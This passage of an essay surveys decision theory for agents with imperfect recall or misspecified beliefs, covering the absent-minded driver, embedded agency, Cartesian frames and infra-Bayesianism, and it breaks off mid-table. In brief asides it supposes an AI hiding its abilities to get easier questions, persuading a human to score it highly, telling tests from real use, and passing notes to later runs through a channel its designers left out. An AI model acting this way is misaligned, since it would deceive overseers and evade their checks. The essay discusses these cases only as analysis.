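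Beliefs and decision theories also have to fit each other in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability. Suppose a program runs once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory between runs. On average, half of the tosses land heads, but only a third of the runs follow heads. Philosophers disagree about which number a run should use as its probability of heads. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a bet, offered on every run, that wins 1.10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A run that uses 1/2 and counts only its own bet will accept, and the program will lose 0.45 per toss on average because it loses the bet twice on tails. A run that uses 1/3 will refuse, and so will a run that uses 1/2 but takes into account that, on tails, the other run will accept if it does.

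Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the model itself, arguing that a theorist can and should describe decision problems so that no path contains two choices the agent can't tell apart. For a program, this could mean treating each run as a separate agent. But the runs share weights, so training can't change how one run responds to an input without changing how the others respond to it. The driver can avoid the dispute by choosing a policy in the bar and never reconsidering it on the road. Some decision theorists call such a policy updateless.

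### A belief that depends on the policy

The driver's belief about where he is comes from a general rule. For an information set $X$ and a policy $b$, the probability of being at history $h$ is

$$P(h\mid X,b)=\frac{p(h\mid b)}{\sum_{h'\in X}p(h'\mid b)}$$

where $p(h\mid b)$ is the chance of reaching $h$ under the policy. For the driver, the probability of being at the first exit is $1/(1+c)$. As with the shop's repeated requests, a theorist therefore can't fix this belief first and then solve for the best policy, but has to find the two together.

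The standard way to model uncertainty, enlarging the hidden state, doesn't help much here. A theorist can add a variable for the number of exits passed, but the usual update computes the new belief from the previous belief and the last action, and the driver remembers neither. At each exit, he has to reconstruct his belief from what he knows about his own policy. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Savage's theory requires states that do not depend on the agent's act. "Being at the second exit" does depend on it, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

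A belief of this kind can shift even when the person holding it has nothing to decide. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. At the start, the passenger gives probability 1/2 to the car's leaving at the first junction. Later, at a junction, he can't remember whether he has already passed one, and the same rule makes him 2/3 sure that this is the first. His probability that the car leaves at the first junction falls to 1/3, although he always knew that he would come to a junction.

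These models also assume that the agent knows its own policy. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 but believes that he always continues. This mistake makes him think he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 and continuing 1. He leaves at the first exit and gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein say that agents who only partly recall their own strategy need a new framework. Trained networks may well need one, since nothing guarantees that a network represents its own policy correctly. Experiments on whether language models can tell tests from real use measure a related belief.

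### Finding a good plan

The driver's best plan can be found with a line of algebra. For larger problems, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that every polynomial of such probabilities is the expected payoff of some problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general. If the agent has perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether any policy reaches a target payoff is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm probably doesn't exist. The decision problem is NP-hard even for trees of depth three with a single information set.

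An alternative is to look for a CDT equilibrium (named after causal decision theory), which is a policy that passes Aumann and colleagues' test at every information set. The 2023 paper proves that a policy is a CDT equilibrium exactly when no small change in its probabilities yields a first-order gain in expected payoff. Gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeated small steps, can therefore search for one. An EDT equilibrium is a policy that passes the evidential version of the test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the difficulty of these problems and extends the comparison to several agents.

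| Goal | One agent, very fine precision | One agent, coarser precision | Several agents, very fine precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium for several agents | NP-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |

Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for any of the problems marked "complete". Those in $\Sigma_2^P$ are probably harder than those in NP. CLS consists of the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD. The results for EDT equilibria with one agent assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each choice. For several agents, the $\Sigma_2^P$ entries concern whether an equilibrium exists. In one game with no Nash equilibrium, a footballer picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks,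 having forgotten her first choice. She scores only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way.

The easier goal, a plan that no run can improve by changing its own choice alone, can lead to much worse plans. Suppose two runs earn 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to go left, neither gains by going right alone, even if the reward for both going right is raised to a million.

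In February 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmarks for problems in which an agent cannot tell which of its choices it is facing, and compared algorithms on 61 of these problems. One family of problems resembles the game Battleship, played by someone who remembers hits but forgets misses. Gurobi, a commercial solver, is guaranteed to find the best plan if it finishes. The other methods look for causal decision theory (CDT) equilibria. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. RM+ is a variant that resets negative totals to zero.

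| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi failed to finish on any tree with more than about 100,000 nodes. On a Battleship-like problem with 2.2 million nodes, regret matching reached a value of 16.36 in 2 hours 22 minutes. AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes but reached only 15.87, and gradient descent was at 16.20 when it hit its four-hour limit. If anything, the comparison favored the gradient methods, because Tewolde and colleagues reported the best of four settings for gradient descent and the best of 27 for AMSGrad, while regret matching has no settings to tune. In the published examples where Gurobi finished, the faster methods found plans just as good. Tewolde and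 colleagues also constructed a problem on which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on an arbitrarily bad plan.

Training changes a policy in small steps towards higher average reward. A network trained on the total reward from all its runs could therefore end up continuing about two thirds of the time at the driver's exits without representing which exit it was at. It would behave like a driver who had worked out that the probability of being at the first exit was 3/5, so its behaviour alone would not show whether it had any belief about where it was.

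## The view that the line between agent and world is the mistake

Even in the absent-minded driver problem, the line between agent and world is clear, because the theorist decides what the driver can do and see and treats everything else as environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that this line hides much of what is difficult about acting in the real world. In their example, Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to images. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. Her action is a fact about that world, and she takes only one, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick the best of several.

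Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, and AIXI is their main example. Embedded agents, like Emmy, have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Any program running on a real computer is embedded in this sense. Someone can edit its memory, and another machine may be running a copy of it.

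An embedded agent can't hold a complete model of its world, because that model would have to include a complete model of the agent. The truth is therefore usually not among its hypotheses. Sometimes no accurate model can exist. For example, nobody can draw an accurate map of an unfinished road if the road crew will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. But the difficulty that most directly affects an agent's options arises even in a world simple enough to know completely.

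### How an agent can prove that it should take less money

Suppose an agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. In a decision table, the answer is obvious. An embedded agent, however, might know its own source code and work out from it what it will do. Suppose it knows that it will take the \$10. If $A$ is taking the \$5 and $B$ is some result, the usual formula gives

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\ \text{and}\ A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

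so the agent has no estimate of what taking the \$5 would lead to.

An agent that uses logic instead of probability gets an answer, but it may be a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that spends a limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$". It takes the \$5 if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and the \$10 otherwise. The program knows its own code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever amount the program takes. If the search is long enough, the program always finds a proof in favour of the \$5 and takes it, though one would expect it to find none.

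Let $P$ now stand for the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets 5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof within reach of the search.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the \$5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. It does not take the \$10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
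5. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own code.
6. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then one can prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "it is provable that", this is $\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$.
7. $P$ is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

Every step is valid, and $P$ is true. But the second half of $P$ is true only because the agent never takes the \$10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's choice makes the proof's conclusion true. Changing the search order helps only sometimes. An agent that tries short proofs first and takes the first bill it proves is better will take the \$10 here, since it is easy to prove what each bill pays. If the universe's code were harder to predict but paid out the same way, the shortest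 proof could be a spurious one that bypasses the complicated code.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to isolate an assumption of the standard model, not to predict that future machines will make this mistake. A decision table lists what each option would lead to, including the options the agent won't take. The theorist can fill in those rows after dividing the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, then imagining different agents in the hole. An agent inside the universe can't observe how the outcome depends on its action, because it only ever sees the outcome of the action it takes.

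A causal influence diagram avoids the problem by treating the decision as a node whose value the agent can set freely. But whoever draws the diagram has to choose which part of the world that node represents. If two copies of a program are running, the node could represent the output of one copy or of both.

### Uncertainty and exploration

One obvious fix is to keep the agent from ever being certain what it will do, so that every action has a positive probability and nothing is divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an estimate can be well defined and still be unreasonable. They imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore associates turning right with being damaged, and because damage would have many other bad consequences, it keeps turning left.

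The same could happen in the shop. Suppose the agent asks the manager only when a fault has scrambled its memory, and an agent with a scrambled memory always loses 40. Its expected profit given that it asks is −40, although asking deliberately would be worth 50. If that estimate keeps the agent from ever asking deliberately, it will never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

The agent can instead try each action at random now and then, a method called epsilon-exploration. This gives it real experience of every action, as long as it can't predict when it is about to explore. But an action can have different consequences when it is part of a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might still hire an agent that steals only rarely and at random, but would reject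 one with a policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft only from random trials would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

Exploration is still a good reason to think a trained network would take the \$10. Training by trial and error samples actions and reinforces those that earn reward, so a network that had tried both bills would learn to take the larger one, regardless of what it could prove about itself. But exploration teaches the network little about an option such as asking the manager if the network almost never tries it.

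An embedded agent might also follow the policy that an earlier self would have committed to. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar half the time. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents each time, so before the draw she would commit to hiding it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities.

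### Two ways to place the line

A theorist who wants to keep the line can try to say more precisely where it falls. A Cartesian world model is an attempt from 2021 that adds the agent's internal state $i$ to the usual environmental state $e$, observation $o$ and action $a$. Four maps connect them:

$$e'\sim\text{execute}(e,a),\quad o\sim\text{observe}(e',a),\quad i'\sim\text{orient}(o,i),\quad a'=\text{decide}(i')$$

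The states, observations and actions are the consequential parts of the model, because they depend on what the agent does. The maps are the structural parts. An agent's goal can concern either kind. For example, an agent that wants a human to approve highly of each of its actions has a reason to convince the human that it deserves a high score. An agent with a structural goal would instead adopt whichever decide map the human would approve of most. A map that led the agent to manipulate people openly would score badly, though one that only appeared safe might score well.

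To evaluate a decide map, the agent imagines replacing its own while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. That fails if other things depend on the map. For example, people ask a system harder questions if it answers well, so an agent that takes this into account might hide its abilities to get easier questions. The model also lets the world affect the agent's internal state only through observations, so it has no arrow for an operator who rewrites the shop agent's memory file.

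*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) lets the line between agent and world move. A Cartesian frame is a triple $(A,E,\cdot)$ in which $A$ is a set of acts, $E$ is a set of states of the environment, and $a\cdot e$ is the outcome of act $a$ in state $e$. This is a decision table without probabilities, and the paper adds a way to relate one table to another. In its example, a driver can take a seaside road or a highway and later discovers a country road. The numbers in the tables are how much she likes each outcome.

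| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (discovered later) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The original frame has only the top two rows. A morphism from it to the larger frame $(B,F,\star)$ is a pair of functions, $g$ from the old acts to the new ones and $h$ from the new states back to the old ones, such that

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

for every old act $a$ and new state $f$. Matching each road and each kind of weather with its counterpart satisfies this. No morphism runs the other way, since neither of the original roads ever gives a 6. The mathematics therefore records that the driver has gained an option.

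As in the shop, a theorist who assumes she considered an option she has never thought of will misread her choices. If she takes the highway, she will seem to have rejected the country road, which is better in every kind of weather, and no belief about the weather could explain that choice.

How many options the driver has also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. The seaside road makes her late when it rains, but otherwise every road gets her there on time. If the frame records only whether she is on time, the highway and the country road have identical rows. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so at this level of description she has two options, and discovering the country road doesn't give her a third. A trained network that represents outcomes more coarsely than the theorist does could lack options for the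 same reason.

Frames also let a theorist draw the line between agent and world around a sales department or the whole corporation, or treat a person who has made a promise as a part of her earlier, freer self. But within any one frame, the agent is still separate from its environment and chooses freely. The mathematics doesn't determine which frame an agent uses, or how the agent comes to notice a new option.

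### The assumption of a fixed policy

The standard model usually assumes that the environment changes while the agent's policy stays the same, and much of the theory relies on this assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers an agent's goal by looking for a single value function that explains all its actions. If the value function could change freely at every step, it could fit any record of behaviour.

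Critics argue that this assumption misleads people and machines that apply it to themselves. A person who puts off a tax return, thinking they will be just as willing to do it next month, overlooks how each delay strengthens the habit. A machine that represented itself as an unchanging rule might attribute its own hardware faults to the environment. It would also struggle to understand an operator trying to modify it, since its model would contain nothing for the operator to change. The assumption can mislead designers too. If they assume that a deployed system's policy cannot change, they may think they have to settle every hard question before deployment, and overlook designs that people could keep correcting.

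Some of these objections apply to the agent's subjective model, not the modeller's. For example, engineers can use the agent model to design a robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't represent itself as an agent. A theorist can also put whatever changes, such as a network's weights, into the state and treat the rule that updates it as fixed. But if the agent's actions can alter every part of itself, including the update rule, nothing is left to call the policy, and the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply. The assumption that something stays fixed is reasonable for a network whose weights have stopped changing, except that any notes it keeps between runs can still change how it behaves.

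### Agents that predict their own actions

A more radical response is to have the agent predict its own actions and everything else with a single model. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and percepts as one sequence, predicts that sequence with a universal mixture, and chooses the action that looks best given those predictions.

Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, in a simple environment where each percept copies the action before it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the mixture never reliably assigns a high probability to the next percept being a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole record of copies falls to zero. Ordinary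 AIXI, which takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts, keeps the probability of the whole record above a fixed positive number.

The universal mixture always assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. Part of the problem can be fixed simply by rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1. The agent then learns any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks its actions. It is not known whether this extends to random environments. Wyeth and Hutter also caution that joint AIXI might never choose the harmful sequences, so it could still behave well in practice. They favour giving the agent a reflective oracle instead, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Such an agent can include itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computation.

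*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this idea with agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. The agent updates its beliefs on both its own actions and what it sees. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent's mixture gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one completely random universe among the hypotheses is enough to meet this requirement.

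Demski and Garrabrant's warning about unreasonable estimates still applies. Suppose the shop agent gives probability 0.99 to a universe in which the manager knows the demand and the agent always places the large order. It gives 0.01 to a universe in which both its actions and the manager's answers are random. To find the value of asking, it supposes that it asks. That rules out the universe in which it never does, leaving only the one in which the answer is worthless. Asking is then worth 20, so the agent places the large order for 30. This makes it still more confident that the manager knows the demand, but its estimate of asking never changes. If its beliefs about the manager were independent of its beliefs about its own habits, asking would be worth

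$$0.99\times50+0.01\times20=49.7$$

Linking the two kinds of belief can also help. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the agent assigns probability $m$ to its opponent making the same choice as it does. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $2m$ and defecting $3-2m$, so the agent should cooperate when $m$ is above 3/4. If it thinks the opponent's choice is independent of its own, defecting always yields 1 more. The paper's agents treat their own choice as evidence about the opponent's, so they can cooperate with copies of themselves. Causal decision theorists would reject this reasoning for the same reasons as in the driver's case.

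### When the line is harmless

A defender of the standard model can say that for present systems the line is close enough to the truth. A language model receives text and returns text, its weights usually don't change while it is in use, and it doesn't decide what to do by searching for proofs about its own code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes this reply more precise. Let $w(\pi,\nu)$ be the probability the agent gives to having policy $\pi$ and being in environment $\nu$. The paper proves that if

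$$w(\pi,\nu)=w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$$

for every pair, and no universe rules out any history, then the embedded agent chooses exactly as a standard one would. The line is harmless, at least for this kind of agent, when what the agent believes about itself tells it nothing about the rest of the world.

The paper also proves that a universal agent which favours simple hypotheses never meets this condition. A universe in which the agent and its environment share parts has a shorter description than one in which they are unrelated, so the agent considers it more likely. This makes independence look like a special case, though it doesn't settle what trained networks believe.

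The line can matter even if a trained system never proves theorems about itself, because the system might judge an action by what usually happens when systems like it take that action. A model trained to predict records of agents at work learns conditional probabilities of this kind. If only confused agents in those records ask the manager, the model may expect asking to go badly. The line could also matter if the system deals with other instances of the same base model and treats its own choice as evidence of theirs, or if it anticipates that someone will retrain it.

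A system might also act through a channel that the theorist left out. Suppose the shop agent keeps no memory between runs, but each order form has a comments box that later runs can read. If the agent uses the box to leave notes for later runs, the theorist's model is wrong about both what the agent can do and what it can remember.

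## Models of an agent whose beliefs leave out the truth

An agent's own model can also leave out the truth, in which case its beliefs are misspecified. The shop agent thought its manager was either informed or guessing. It gave no probability to the manager reading the sales chart upside down, so it could never discover that this was happening. The opposite assumption, realizability, is that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with positive probability. Game theorists say that beliefs meeting this assumption contain a "grain of truth".

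Demski and Garrabrant explain how much of Bayesian reasoning survives without this assumption. Score an agent's predictions by adding up $-\log p$ for each thing that happens, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave it. If the agent starts by giving hypothesis $h$ probability $\pi(h)$, then

$$\text{agent's total loss}\;\le\;\text{total loss of }h+\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The agent can't predict much worse than its best hypothesis, even if all its hypotheses are false. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be very inaccurate, and it may get cause and effect wrong. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

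In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a computational reason why an embedded agent can't simply include the truth among its hypotheses. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. That excludes any world that contains the agent. The argument still allows true beliefs about small, isolated matters such as next week's demand. An agent might even know the exact laws of physics, but it couldn't work out what they predict, which it would need to do to apply Bayes's rule.

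### The best-fitting wrong hypothesis

Economists have studied where an agent with misspecified beliefs ends up. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, separate the objective game from the agent's subjective model, which is a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\theta$ gives a probability $Q_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every consequence $y$ of every action $x$. Let $Q$ be the true probabilities and $\sigma(x)$ the probability that the agent takes action $x$. For a single agent with no private information, the misfit of a hypothesis is

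$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The outer sum weights it by how often the agent takes each action, so a hypothesis has zero misfit if it is right about the outcomes of the actions the agent actually takes. A strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal for some belief that gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest misfit.

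In the shop, suppose that even an informed manager sometimes makes mistakes. The agent gives probability 1/2 each to the hypotheses that the manager is right 90% of the time and 50% of the time. It therefore expects a right answer 70% of the time, which makes asking worth $70\times0.7-20=29$. The agent places the large order instead, because that is worth 30. Ordering reveals the demand but nothing about the manager, so both hypotheses have zero misfit and the agent's belief never changes. If the manager is in fact right 90% of the time, asking would earn 43, so the agent earns 13 less every week than it could, even though it gave the true hypothesis probability 1/2.

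Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. It depends on the agent considering only the current week. A patient agent would probably ask, since the expected loss from asking is only 1. Asking occasionally at random would also correct the belief.

Experimenting does not help if the truth is missing. Suppose the manager reads the chart upside down and is right only 10% of the time. When the agent asks, the misfits of its two hypotheses are

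$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx1.76\quad\text{(informed)},\qquad 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}\approx0.37\quad\text{(guessing)}$$

After ten answers, nine of them wrong, the agent's odds that the manager is informed fall from even to less than one in a million, because guessing fits the answers better. The agent stops asking and places the large order, which earns 30, when it could earn 43 by asking and doing the opposite of what the answer suggests. Further experiments would only make it more confident that the manager is guessing.

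An agent's choices also affect which hypothesis fits best, and this can prevent it from settling on any one action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so it should always charge 2 and earn 68. But it only considers demand lines that are less steep than the true one. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line implies that it would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line implies that it would earn more than 50 at the low price, compared with the 20 it is earning. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36 and believes that both prices earn about 67.

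An agent with a wrong model can still choose the best action. In another example, a worker faces a progressive income tax but believes that each extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. In equilibrium, she learns the correct average rate on the extra income from a little more work, and works the right amount. If she instead believes that tax is a fixed share of total income, she mistakes the average rate on her whole income for the rate on extra income and works too much.

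Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents like these settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, at least when small random disturbances affect their payoffs, though it may never settle. The account may also apply to learners that don't use Bayes's rule, since Halbert White showed in 1982 that fitting a model by maximum likelihood leads to the same minimum of misfit. Language models learn to predict text in much this way, though mostly from text that people wrote. When a network is trained by trial and error, its own actions generate the data, as the monopolist's do.

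The theory predicts which false beliefs will last instead of assuming that the agent's beliefs are true. But to make that prediction, the theorist must already know the true environment and the agent's set of hypotheses.

### Abandoning a model

Esponda and Pouzo assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses gives positive probability to everything that can happen. If none did, Bayes's rule would divide by zero. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models how an agent might respond to evidence it had considered impossible.

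They describe the world with structural equations, one for each variable, as Sjölander does. A causal model $M$ is a complete set of these equations. Some background conditions $u$ vary at random, and the agent knows their probabilities $\pi(u)$. An action consists of an intervention on some variables and a list of the variables the agent observes afterwards.

The agent's beliefs form a conditional probability system. For every non-empty set $F$ of models under consideration, there is a distribution $\mu_F$ that describes what the agent would believe on learning that the true model is in $F$. These distributions must satisfy

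$$\mu_F(F)=1,\qquad \mu_F(H)=\mu_G(H)\,\mu_F(G)\quad\text{whenever } H\subseteq G\subseteq F$$

The second condition is the ordinary rule for conditional probability when $\mu_F(G)$ is positive. But $\mu_G$ exists even if $\mu_F(G)$ is zero, so the agent has a reserve belief for cases it had ruled out. After each observation, the agent discards the models that could not have produced that observation. If this removes every model it currently believes in, the agent switches to its reserve belief about the remaining models and updates that.

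Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty makes people hunt snakes, and the snakes disappear. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding snakes for the money, the number of snakes rises, and his utility is −5. He had given this outcome zero probability, so he turns to his reserve belief, which is the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

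He recovers only because Halpern and colleagues put the truth in his reserve belief. They regard reserve beliefs as the theorist's description of how an agent will react, which the agent need not anticipate. The framework includes a rule for replacing a refuted model but no account of how an agent would come up with the replacement.

An agent in this framework also cares about what it will learn. Let $M^a$ be the model $M$ after action $a$, and $\bar\mu$ the agent's current belief. The value of the action is

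$$\mathrm{Val}(a,\mu)=\sum_{M,u}\bar\mu(M)\,\pi(u)\Big[U(M^a,u)+\delta\max_{a'}\mathrm{Val}(a',\mu^a_{M,u})\Big]$$

where $U$ is the immediate utility, $\delta$ discounts the future, and $\mu^a_{M,u}$ is the belief the agent would hold after seeing the result. A steady state is an action that is best by this measure and whose results never change the agent's current belief.

A steady state can rest on a false belief. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that prays before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises after every prayer, as both the tribe's model and the true one predict. The tribe could tell the models apart only by skipping a prayer, which it is certain would be a disaster. Even a patient agent would not run such a test if it were certain of its model, because it would see no value in the result.

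If the background conditions never vary and the true model is among those the system covers, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. If the conditions are random, it may never settle. Suppose an agent can choose left or right, and each wins half the time. The agent considers two models, one in which right wins 75% of the time and left 50%, and another in which these figures are reversed. If it favours the first model, it chooses right. Each win then multiplies the odds on that model by 3/2 and each loss halves them, so a win and a loss together reduce the odds by a quarter. Eventually the agent switches to left, which lowers the odds on the second model in the same way, so it keeps switching forever.

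This agent loses nothing by switching, since both choices have the same payoff. The example matters more because it shows how an agent can fail to ever use its reserve beliefs. Both of its models allow wins and losses on either side, so it never sees anything they rule out. The upside-down manager presents the same problem. An agent certain that the manager was always right would have to reconsider after the first wrong answer, but one that sensibly allows for mistakes can explain any series of answers, however badly, and so never looks beyond its two hypotheses.

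In a final version of the model, the agent suspects that its hypotheses may be incomplete, a state that theories of unawareness also study. It gives each action a probability $\xi(a)$ of revealing something it cannot currently explain, and puts a value $v^*$ on such a discovery:

$$\mathrm{Val}^*(a)=\xi(a)\,v^*+\big(1-\xi(a)\big)\times(\text{expected value of } a \text{ on current beliefs})$$

The expected value in this formula includes future choices, which the agent judges in the same way. For a single week in the shop, asking was worth 29 and the large order 30. If the agent sees a 5% chance that asking will reveal something inexplicable, and no such chance for the large order, then asking is worth $0.05v^*+27.55$. If $v^*$ is above 49, this exceeds 30 and the agent asks. Even an agent that is certain of its model can therefore have a reason to experiment. But the agent can't calculate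 $v^*$ from its model, since it is the value of something the agent can't describe. The theory doesn't determine what $v^*$ or the 5% should be either.

### Planning for the worst case

Many alignment researchers want a guarantee about how well an agent will do even if it has no exact description of its world. Kosoy and her collaborators developed infra-Bayesianism for this purpose, as she explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In this theory, a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't have to say how likely each of them is. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. Given a set $C$, the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected utility:

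$$\max_a\ \min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb E_p[U(a)]$$

Suppose the shop agent knows that its manager is always right but knows only that the probability of high demand is either 0.3 or 0.7.

| Option | High demand has probability 0.3 | High demand has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| Small order | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask, then order | 34 | 66 | 34 |

The agent asks. If it instead knows that demand is equally likely to be high or low, but not whether the manager is right 90% or 50% of the time, the large order is worth 30 however reliable the manager is. In the worst case, asking and following the answer is worth 15. Asking but placing the large order anyway is worth 20. Both are less than 30, so the agent doesn't ask. Planning for the worst case protects it from bad answers but also keeps it from learning whether the answers are good.

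The main advantage of sets is that a set can contain the truth without describing it in full. The hypothesis "at least 80% of the manager's answers are wrong" covers the upside-down manager without specifying anything about charts. Under this hypothesis, asking the manager and doing the opposite is worth at least $70\times0.8-20=36$, more than the large order. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign ordinary probabilities to several sets like this one and learn which fits. An agent with only the original two hypotheses would still miss this opportunity.

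Learning requires some care because an agent that plans for the worst case may reverse its plan. Suppose a shop receives a rush order in half of all weeks. In the other weeks, it earns nothing under hypothesis A and 100 under hypothesis B. The agent can fill a rush order safely, earning 40 under either hypothesis, or quickly, earning 60 under A and nothing under B.

| | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
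|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to fill it safely | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Plan to fill it quickly | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Order has arrived, fill it safely | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Order has arrived, fill it quickly | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Before the week begins, filling the order quickly looks better. Once the order arrives, an agent that forgets about the other weeks will fill it safely instead. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching a constant to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the pair as $(\lambda\mu,b)$, which values a payoff function $f$ at $\lambda\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair becomes

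$$(\lambda\mu,\,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here, $L$ is 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is the agent's payoff. The payoff from the possibilities that did not happen moves into $b$. In the example, $b$ becomes 0 under A and 50 under B, so the agent still compares 20 with 30 and fills the order quickly. Like an updateless agent, such an agent follows the plan it would have made in advance, even though filling the order quickly might earn nothing once the order has arrived.

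Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one test, it chose between two arms of a slot machine that paid off 70% and 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of producing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of how likely the world was to be risky, while the Bayesian agents started from a fixed estimate.

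| Agent | Median regret when 99% of worlds are risky | Median regret when 1% are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
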